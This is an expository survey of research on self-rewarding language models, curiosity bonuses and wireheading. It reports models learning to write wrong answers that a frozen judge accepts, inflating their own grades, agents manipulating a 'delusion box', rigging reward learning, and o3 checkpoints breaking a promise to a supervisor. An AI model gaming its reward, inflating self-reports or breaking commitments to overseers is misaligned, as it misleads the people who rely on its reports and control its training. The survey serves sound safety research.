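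In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a simpler judge that only marks an answer correct or incorrect. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, so the model being trained was not strictly judging itself. The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Checking a solution is easier than finding one, because it takes a line of arithmetic rather than a search.

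The team tried four judging prompts. With the most explicit one, the model improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The researchers could tell which prompt worked because they could also check the answers with the program. On a task without such a program, all four might have looked equally successful.

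Simonds and colleagues then had the model write its own practice integrals, solve them and grade the results. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, against 42% for GPT-4o. The exam has only 20 problems, so that lead is less than one problem. The model's improvement over its own starting score, which they report as 8%, is more relevant. Progress then stopped, which they attribute to the frozen judge, much as Yuan and colleagues would have predicted.

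In a further test, a different 7B model rose from 50% to 67% on these integrals with GPT-4o as its judge, although GPT-4o could solve only 42% of them. This is good evidence that a judge can give useful grades on problems it often fails to solve, though the model was not judging itself.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training a model on its own output can help even though it adds no new information, because the model may hold knowledge that its usual output doesn't show. In this process, which they call sharpening, training shifts probability toward the answers that the model itself rates most highly.

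The main example of hidden knowledge is the answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the first word of an answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow A, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 0.2. One continuation of B has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and misses its own most probable answer. Finding that answer among all possible texts can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but scoring an answer that is already written takes only one multiplication per word.

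Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. This beat taking a single random sample for every combination of model and task. On every task, at least one model also did better with this method than by always taking the likeliest next word, though not every model did. Training a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on the selected answers raised its accuracy on a set of harder math problems by 19% in relative terms, but by only 1.8% on GSM8K. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, because the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

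A prompted judge needs a different kind of advantage, and *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a way to measure it. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts when judging its own work, minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 of them correct, and its judge accepts 32 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57% are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 17 points. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero.

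On school math problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less, so they had nothing to learn from their own grades. With the more stable ways of asking for a verdict, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used for pretraining. This is perhaps the best evidence for self-judging as a long-term plan, since it suggests that larger models have more to gain.

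The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues gave models small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Only the largest models benefited from filtering. It added 17 percentage points to Qwen-2 72B's 8.8% accuracy, but the 7B model from the same family gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size, even though the 72B model answered 41% correctly. The researchers argue that this is because a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor check it.

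Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate that explanation by distinguishing three sources of the gap. With computational problems, a solution can be far harder to find than to check. With matters of taste, a model may recognize better writing than it can produce, as people do. With facts, giving a yes-or-no verdict is simpler than producing the right words from the whole vocabulary. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. All the models could confirm the facts before they could state them, and the ability to confirm lasted longer when training moved on to other material. In tests with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 could also recognize moderately well-covered facts that they could not recall.

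The two results probably differ because the models are judging different sets of answers. Davidson and colleagues show the model a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. A self-judging model sees only its own attempts, so being able to recognize the right answer doesn't help if none of them contains it.

They also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model in this state that judged its own answers would reward outdated answers as well as current ones.

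Even where a gap exists, training shrinks it. Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly on math problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in models of every size they tried. The answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to be right on its first few attempts but less likely to find the correct answer even once in many attempts.

### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

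Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for the loop. Their reward in round t is a confidence reward like the average log-probability above, but without the division by the answer's length:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x).

In each round, the model writes two answers to each prompt. An update similar to direct preference optimization then favors the answer with the higher reward and applies the usual penalty for moving away from the previous model.

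The theory depends on the probability the model gives its most likely answer. The condition number κ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by that probability. If the probability is always 0.5, κ is 2, and if it is always 0.01, κ is 100. A round fails on a prompt if the new model's most likely answer still has a probability of 0.5 or less.

For a single round, Fu and colleagues prove that hard cases exist in which every self-rewarding method fails on a share of prompts of at least roughly

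√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model, |Π| the number of models that training could produce, and n the number of training examples. A model that spreads its probability thinly over a million answers therefore needs millions of examples before one round can be reliable.

For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the share of prompts where the favorite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

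(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The proof assumes that training can produce the ideal result of each update and that the penalty is weak enough for the number of examples. It also assumes that the favorite answer has a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round and leads the runner-up by a margin γ. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition lets a model overcome a poor start.

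The definitions give little support to that conclusion. The minimum probability c also applies to the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit. If c = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the first term is 10, and the second is at most 10 after one round and about 0.9 after three. The largest possible total falls from 20 to about 10.9, and further rounds cannot bring it below 10. A very poor starting model, which gives almost no probability even to its most likely answer, makes c tiny and the whole guarantee weak.

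A more basic limit is that success in these theorems means confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. With the penalty weight set to 1, the ideal update squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. Repeating this update moves two answers that start at 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.69 and 0.31, then to 0.84 and 0.16, then to 0.96 and 0.04. The answer that starts ahead stays ahead, which makes the model more reliable if that answer is right, but the result still counts as a success under the theorem if it is wrong.

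The reward in the theorems also differs greatly from the one Yuan and colleagues used. Their judge reads a finished answer, writes a justification and gives a score, so it can give five points to an answer that the model had only a tiny chance of writing. A log-probability reward would score that answer near the bottom. Each extra word also lowers an answer's log-probability or at best leaves it unchanged, whereas answers more than doubled in length under the prompted judge. Huang and colleagues point out that a judge's score could replace the log-probability in their general framework, but they call the log-probability a "stylized" reward and prove their theorems only for that. Neither set of proofs explains why the Llama 2 experiment worked.

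## The case against rewards that the learner can influence

Supporters of curiosity and self-judging want the reward to change as the learner improves. Other researchers see a danger in this, because a learner that can affect its own reward can raise it by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task better, and interfering may be easier. Researchers call this interference wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

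### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, state the worry mathematically. Their idealized agents consider every computer program that could be producing their observations, give each a prior probability, discard those that the observations contradict, and take the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody could build such an agent, but because it has unlimited computing power, any odd behavior must come from its utility function rather than a lack of skill.

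The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent sends an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on whatever the world produced, and the agent observes the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can swap it for one that always shows the same picture or reports the highest reward. The box represents any shortcut that would let a real agent control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

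Ring and Orseau asked what four agents with different utility functions would do with the box.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to replace that number with 1. Suppose the agent believes with probability p that the box exists, and could earn r on average without it. On a scale where constant maximum reward is worth 1, using the box is worth more than p, and leaving it alone is worth less than p × r + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

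The goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with each step of delay. The agent programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the fake one takes 3, the fake one is worth trying when the probability that the box exists is at least 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes fewer mistakes discovering the box than it would learning to predict a complicated world. It then programs the box to output something predictable and stops making errors. To do this, it has to shut out the world altogether, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change its reward and still let other information through.

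The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate programs as possible. It can learn little about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it has no reason to use the box all the time. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, but they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as statements with supporting arguments, and Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are not complete proofs.

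The paper then lets the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, a reward-seeking agent with a box acts exactly like one whose only task is to survive, because only losing its code could end its supply of reward. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it must observe the world to avoid danger, but observing brings prediction errors. Ring and Orseau conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence.

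### Confidence and curiosity at the box

A language model trained on a confidence reward resembles the prediction-seeking agent, since both earn the most reward when they get what they expected. The language model doesn't need a box to control what it sees, because it writes the text that determines its reward and can choose text that it finds easy to predict. A curious agent is more like the knowledge-seeker, because it soon stops earning reward from a world that repeats itself. Although both rewards come from the learner's own predictions, a confidence reward encourages the learner to avoid the unfamiliar observations that a curiosity reward would encourage it to seek.

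How well curiosity protects an agent depends on whether the box can generate random observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the real world if the box cannot generate them. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent picks actions that maximize the entropy of its observations, so with a box that can, it could end up watching its own random numbers. Similarly, an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep changing channels on a noisy television.

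In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed a knowledge-seeking agent that does not count noise as information. Its utility is the expected change in its beliefs about which world it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, compared it with two agents that seek entropy. In one test, a tile next to the starting position in a 10-by-10 grid emitted random observations. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there and stopped exploring, while the 2013 agent explored normally.

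In another test, the only randomness came from a tile that gave a reward three times in four. The agent that sought information visited 99% of the grid within 200 steps, compared with 87% and 73% for the two that sought entropy. These figures are averages over 50 runs with a world model that treats each tile separately.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows what its own program will do, but a neural network often would not. A short deterministic program can produce numbers that look random to the network, so its world model would keep failing to predict them and a reward based on prediction error would stay high. A real curious agent might therefore use a box that an ideal knowledge-seeker would ignore.

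As an alternative, Hibbard suggests computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its observations. His example is his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model. He would avoid any delusion that made the model wrong, because it would not help the dogs. The utility in this scheme depends on a model that changes with learning, as a self-computed reward does, but the agent has a reason to leave the delusion box alone.

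The designer has to describe a dog in terms that will match something in a model that doesn't exist yet, which is difficult. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two simple examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Still, the proposal suggests that including the learner's model in the reward isn't enough to cause self-delusion.

### Rigging the choice of reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that must learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, on the assumption that it is easier to succeed as a banker.

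Formally, a learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability that depends on the complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if that probability always has the form

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Facts about the environment then determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If the two parents always agree, asking either of them simply tells the child which answer they share.

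A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then determines the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

A process can also be *unriggable but influenceable*. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so no policy changes that chance. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the outcome.

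A chess example shows how this can cause trouble. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward to earn 1 if its opponent wins instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

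Riggable processes can have a worse fault, in which the learner chooses an action that scores lower under every reward function because the action changes which function applies. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions. The child asks the mother and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would give only 1. But the banker function would have given 10 for asking the father, and the doctor function gives 0 for asking the mother, so asking the mother scores 1 less under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabeling the reward functions can give any riggable process this fault.

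One proposed fix is to tie the reward to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the note.

The test of the repair uses a small grid where the father is one step away and the mother is two. The agent can then collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent treats her answer as correct even if it never asks her. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

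| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own standard | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only the actual answer makes the money worth 10. In the second row, it avoids asking anyone. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so it takes the money and scores 4.9 by that mixed reward.

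The repair requires a default policy and a reliable way to work out what would have happened under it. It also can't improve the mother's advice. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging must decide a great deal in advance.

### Applying the definitions to self-computed rewards

Taken literally, the definitions don't rule out any self-computed reward. The learner's parameters are a product of its history, so the reward is a single fixed function of that history, and with only one candidate reward function, the learner has nothing to rig. The definitions become useful once we specify what the reward is supposed to measure.

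Suppose a language model is working on a problem whose answer is either 12 or 15. One candidate reward function rewards 12 and the other rewards 15. If an answer key decides between them, the process is uninfluenceable, because nothing the model writes can change the key. A majority-vote reward is riggable, because if the model writes 15 more often, 15 becomes the rewarded answer. The same can happen when a model grades answers with its current weights, since each round of training may change which answer the next judge scores higher.

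Freezing the judge stops the learner from changing the standard but doesn't correct errors already in it. If a frozen judge always marks 15 as correct when the answer is 12, the learner can exploit that error even though it can't rig the judge. The model trained by Simonds and colleagues exploited its frozen judge in this way, by learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

A curious agent's reward is meant to show where the agent has most left to learn, which depends on what it already knows and so on where it has been. The agent's policy therefore affects which places give reward, as the designers intended. But when the world model can learn, each visit to a place usually reduces the reward there, whereas each vote for the answer 15 makes 15 more likely to keep being rewarded.

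A far-sighted agent could still gain by learning slowly if its reward is the prediction error itself. If the error on some event starts at 0.5 and halves at every visit, the rewards add up to 1. If the agent can find less informative examples that reduce the error by only a tenth each time, the rewards add up to 5. Rewarding learning progress removes this incentive because the total is the first error minus the last, which is 0.5 at either speed. This holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and increases in error count against the agent.

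### An experiment with self-graded answers

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, took the argument from ideal agents to actual language models. They begin with a lemma about an agent whose reward depends on what the measuring device reports rather than on the true state of the world. It makes three assumptions:

1. Some action always produces the maximum reported reward, which is 1.
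2. Every action that works only through the task produces an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
3. The manipulating action is always available.

Let γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. An agent that always manipulates earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better. An agent that works on the task for one step and then behaves as well as possible earns at most

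r + γ/(1 − γ).

Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), manipulation has the higher value by at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the two values are 10 and 9.8. Manipulation has the higher value for any discount factor, so making the agent more or less patient does not help.

For a self-grading language model, an action consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. The manipulating action is to give a grade of 1, which can accompany any answer, good or bad. The lemma therefore shows that an inflated grade earns more reward than an honest one. It doesn't show that a bad answer earns more than a good one, because the quality of the answer has no effect on the reward.

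The experiment compared three conditions.

| Condition | What the model produces | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An outside score |
| Honest | An answer, then a grade | An outside score, with the grade ignored |
| Selfgrade | An answer, then a grade | The model's own grade |

Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. The outside score for the summaries was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

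The model was trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an output more likely if its reward is above a running average. In the two conditions with grades, every update changed the probability of both the answer and the grade. Both conditions used the same prompts, so comparing the two isolates the effect of rewarding the model for its grade.

On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its true score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. On summarization, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored the grade. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. In the Honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic.

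Of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, 0.55 appeared without any incentive to inflate, and rewarding the grade added about 0.37. The Honest condition did not reward accurate grades either, so it gave the models no particular incentive to correct their overconfidence. ROUGE may also exaggerate this overconfidence, because a good summary that uses different words from the reference can get a low score.

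Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work looks less promising there. The grading scale may also explain part of the pattern, because higher true scores on easier tasks leave less room for inflation. A grade can't exceed 1, so a model with a true score of 0.05 can inflate by up to 0.95, while one with a true score of 0.75 can inflate by at most 0.25.

Mistral scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a capable model may learn the task and manipulate the reward at the same time. But this condition did not reward correct sums, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it had before training.

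### Where the grade is not part of the action

The experiment gives the model unusually direct control over its reward. The model writes a grade, receives that grade as reward, and becomes more likely to write similar grades. Most of the self-judging systems described earlier score answers in a separate pass and train the model only on the answers.

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, a model that gave all its answers five points would gain nothing, because the researchers discarded answers with tied scores. Group relative policy optimization has the same safeguard. So the simplest form of the lemma's manipulating action is not available in these systems.

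The danger returns if the model is also trained to judge, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where the judge's grades gradually rose. The reward there depended less directly on the size of the grade than in Africa and Ting's experiment, but the meta-judge's bias toward high scores had a similar effect.

With a separate judge, the lemma can still apply to the answer itself. The first assumption holds if some kind of answer always gets full marks regardless of quality, and the third holds if the model can always write it. The lemma assumes that such answers exist, so experiments are needed to test whether a model finds answers that convince a separate judging pass.

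In their forum post on the work, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting explain that developers usually filter self-evaluation data before training on it, so they don't present their result as a warning about most current systems. They expect more trouble if models come to learn continuously from their own evaluations without supervision. When a reader asked whether two models could avoid the problem by grading each other, the reply was that grades would probably inflate anyway, because each model could still influence its own grade through the other, although Africa and Ting had not tested this.

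### Whether an agent comes to seek its reward

The lemma and the delusion box describe the best policy for a given reward, but they don't show that training will find it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the usual methods of reinforcement learning generally do not produce agents that aim at reward. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When a person enjoys eating pizza, the thoughts that become stronger are the ones the person was having, which are mostly about friends, the nearby restaurant and the slice on the plate.

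Turner applies this to a robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. The robot might later work out that pressing a button would deliver reward directly. But it has never acted to get reward, so training has given it no motive to seek reward. Pressing the button might also change the robot so that it no longer picked up trash, which would give it a reason not to press it.

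The argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy based on actions it has tried. Turner accepts that an agent like Ring and Orseau's would seek reward, because it chooses actions by calculating future reward. Some simpler algorithms are also guaranteed in theory to reach the reward-maximizing policy, but only if they explore thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

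The self-grading experiment is compatible with Turner's account. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, one of the methods he discusses. The models already gave summaries generous grades, so training had plenty of high grades to strengthen and didn't need a model that understood or wanted reward. The experiment therefore can't show that either model was seeking reward. Turner considers a model a reward-seeker if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The models never faced that choice, because they could give a good summary the top grade.

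His argument is more reassuring about a distant shortcut than about one that the learner uses by accident. A robot may finish training without ever touching the reward button, but a model that has to grade each of its answers affects its own reward every time.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. Wanting reward is one such pattern, and it competes with simpler habits that earn the same reward. Turner suggests that varied training could favor wanting reward, because a habit suited to mazes is reinforced only in mazes, while thinking about reward might be reinforced in every task. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking comes to dominate under sufficiently diverse training even if it is rare at the start.

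Turner has since become less skeptical. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he notes that language models learn about reward from their pretraining text, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward-seeker. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model toward rewriting its own reward function, but the model almost never did so. He sees most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing code just to pass the tests, as finding an unintended solution to the task.

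Some readers of the essay doubted that this distinction matters much, except where a model can overwrite the reward directly. Self-grading is such a case, because the reward is a number in the model's own output and the model can change it without access to the training computer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what earns reward. They took checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and found that the task required it.

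A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the supposed grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

These results are hard to explain if reinforcement learning only strengthens habits that have nothing to do with reward. But they do not refute Turner's prediction, because Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any model whose behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, even if it pleases the grader for some further purpose. The promise test also did not make the model choose between finishing the task and pleasing a grader that wanted completion, since finishing the task would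 do both. The grader that trained o3 was not o3, and a comparable test on a self-judging model would have to change what the model believes about its own grading.

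## Whether the reward is about the world or about the model's own output

A learner has less influence over its reward when the reward depends partly on something the learner did not produce, such as the observations that test a curious agent's predictions. In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that a system without such a test should not be called curious.

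A language model deployed as an agent is a fixed function from the text so far to probabilities for the next token. Developers can make its output more varied by sampling more randomly, drawing many answers or searching through partial ones. They can also give it new documents. None of this changes the function, so the paper calls such agents stochastic rather than curious.

### Five conditions for curiosity

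The paper sets out five "commitments":

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Predicting its own output doesn't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes in it.
3. **Act to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
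4. **Retain the improvement.** What the agent learned remains available after the observations have dropped out of its context, the text the model can take in at once.
5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent picks its own questions.

The fifth applies only when nobody has given the agent a question. The paper's example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic agent thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the available experiments, runs the most informative experiment and uses the result to choose the next one.

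The first condition rules out many rewards that their designers call curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues object to bonuses for improbable answers, to rewards for consistency among a model's own lines of reasoning, and to treating varied research ideas as exploration. They say these signals have the wrong prediction target. A model can produce more varied text without learning anything about how the world responds.

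One of the three objections the paper answers is that a model already learns from its context, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can meet the first two conditions, but they reply that the model doesn't choose actions for what they would teach it, and that it loses the improvement when the observations leave the context. They add that different prompting cannot fix either fault. That seems too strong, because WorldLLM, one of the systems they approve of, also leaves the language model's weights unchanged and stores what it has learned as text in the prompt.

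Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment. The paper replies that running a command and reading the result is enough only if the result improves a prediction. It cites work by Engländer and colleagues in which agents came across useful information but did not act on it.

The last objection is that reinforcement learning does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that the weights usually change between episodes, too late to affect the agent's next action in the current one. This is a fair point about deployed agents, but requiring changes within an episode would disqualify almost any reward used to train a language model, however well grounded. The first condition is more useful for training rewards, and the table applies it to six such rewards.

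| Reward | What the model computes | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity bonus | How improbable its own answer was | Nothing, though an answer key sets the main reward |
| Split-vote reward for writing problems | How far a solver's answers agree | Nothing |
| Progress on goals | The change in its expected success rate | Whether its attempts succeeded |
| Surprise at an observation | How improbable the observation was | The observation |
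| Change of belief | Its verdict on a hypothesis before and after a test | The result of the test |
| Help in predicting real text | How much its reasoning raised the text's probability | Text that somebody else wrote |

### A bonus for surprising answers

Models trained against an answer key often settle on a few ways of answering. In *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a bonus that would prevent this. They first tried rewarding answers unlike those the model had given before. They turned each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, treated the list as a point in space, and counted the points in each region, but most landed in the same few regions.

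They then used the model's own surprise. For a question q and an answer o of T tokens, the bonus is

B(q, o) = −(1/T) × Σ log π(o_t | q, o_<t),

where π is the model in training. Perplexity, the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is e raised to this number. The formula is the average log-probability reward with its sign reversed, so an answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 earns +0.69 instead of −0.69. One design pays the model for being sure and the other for being unsure, and neither compares the answer with anything outside the model.

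The full reward does include an outside check, because Dai and colleagues add the bonus to the answer key's reward r:

total reward = r + ω_t × min(|r|/κ, α × B).

The constant α sets the scale of the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the main reward, and the weight ω_t changes during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 4 and both α and ω_t equal to 1. With the bonus, a correct answer earns 1.10 if B is 0.1 and 1.25 if B is 0.5, while a wrong answer earns −0.90 and −0.75 for the same values of B. Unfamiliar correct answers therefore earn the largest reward, and confident mistakes receive the largest penalty.

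The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of math problems. This average depended on how they reduced the bonus.

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| Full strength, then an abrupt cut | 50.6% |

A constant bonus was no better than none. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it, which suggests the bonus helped the model find new solutions but made it harder to settle on good ones. The gains were modest. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.3%, a gain of less than one problem. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%.

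The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. Under ordinary training, this difference was present at first but gradually vanished.

*CDE* also tests a bonus that fits the first condition better. Some training methods use a critic, a network that estimates from a partial answer what reward the finished answer will get. Dai and colleagues gave the critic up to 16 outputs, each trained on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model for partial answers on which they disagreed. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. These estimates predict whether the finished answer will match the answer key, so they can be wrong about something outside the model. Their disagreement also shrank steadily during training, as expected of a curiosity reward. Amayuelas and colleagues criticize only the perplexity bonus.

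### Surprising text and the noisy television

Dai and colleagues warn that an uncapped bonus could lead a model to write improbable, poor-quality text. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of single-token novelty bonuses in general, because a model can raise its score by becoming incoherent.

The noisy-TV problem arises because learning can close the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones but cannot remove the entropy of the outcome. If the model draws the next token from its own probabilities, there is no gap, and the average bonus for that token is the model's entropy. A model that chooses evenly between two sensible words earns 0.69 on average, while one that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens writes gibberish and earns 11.5.

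In this respect the bonus is worse than a noisy television, because the model can generate the randomness itself instead of having to find it in its environment. Checking answers against a key reduces the risk. Gibberish rarely ends in the right answer, so a model that gives up correct answers for a small capped bonus loses reward overall. With the constant bonus in *CDE*, the model's entropy kept fluctuating, but its accuracy was the same as without the bonus.

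Some methods measure novelty over a whole line of reasoning, for example by estimating how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before. Odd word choices should raise such a score less. Yang and colleagues consider these signals more meaningful but doubt that they reliably pick out new ideas. They also found no study that compares the various bonuses on the same benchmark.

### Problems that split the solver's vote

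A model can also write its own practice problems, and then it needs a reward for writing good ones. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of the same model, one to propose math problems and one to solve them. The solver answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. A five-to-five split earns 1, seven matching answers earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing. The idea is that a solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time.

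The team then has the proposer write 8,000 problems and keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The solver trains on these with a majority-vote reward, and the cycle repeats. No answer key is used, so "right about half the time" means only that about half of the solver's answers match. A problem at the edge of the solver's ability can split the vote, but so can one with two possible readings or a missing number. Discarding problems with fewer than three matching answers removes many badly written ones, but an ambiguous problem that splits the vote evenly passes the filter and earns the proposer the maximum reward. Such a problem resembles the noisy television because practice cannot make its answer certain.

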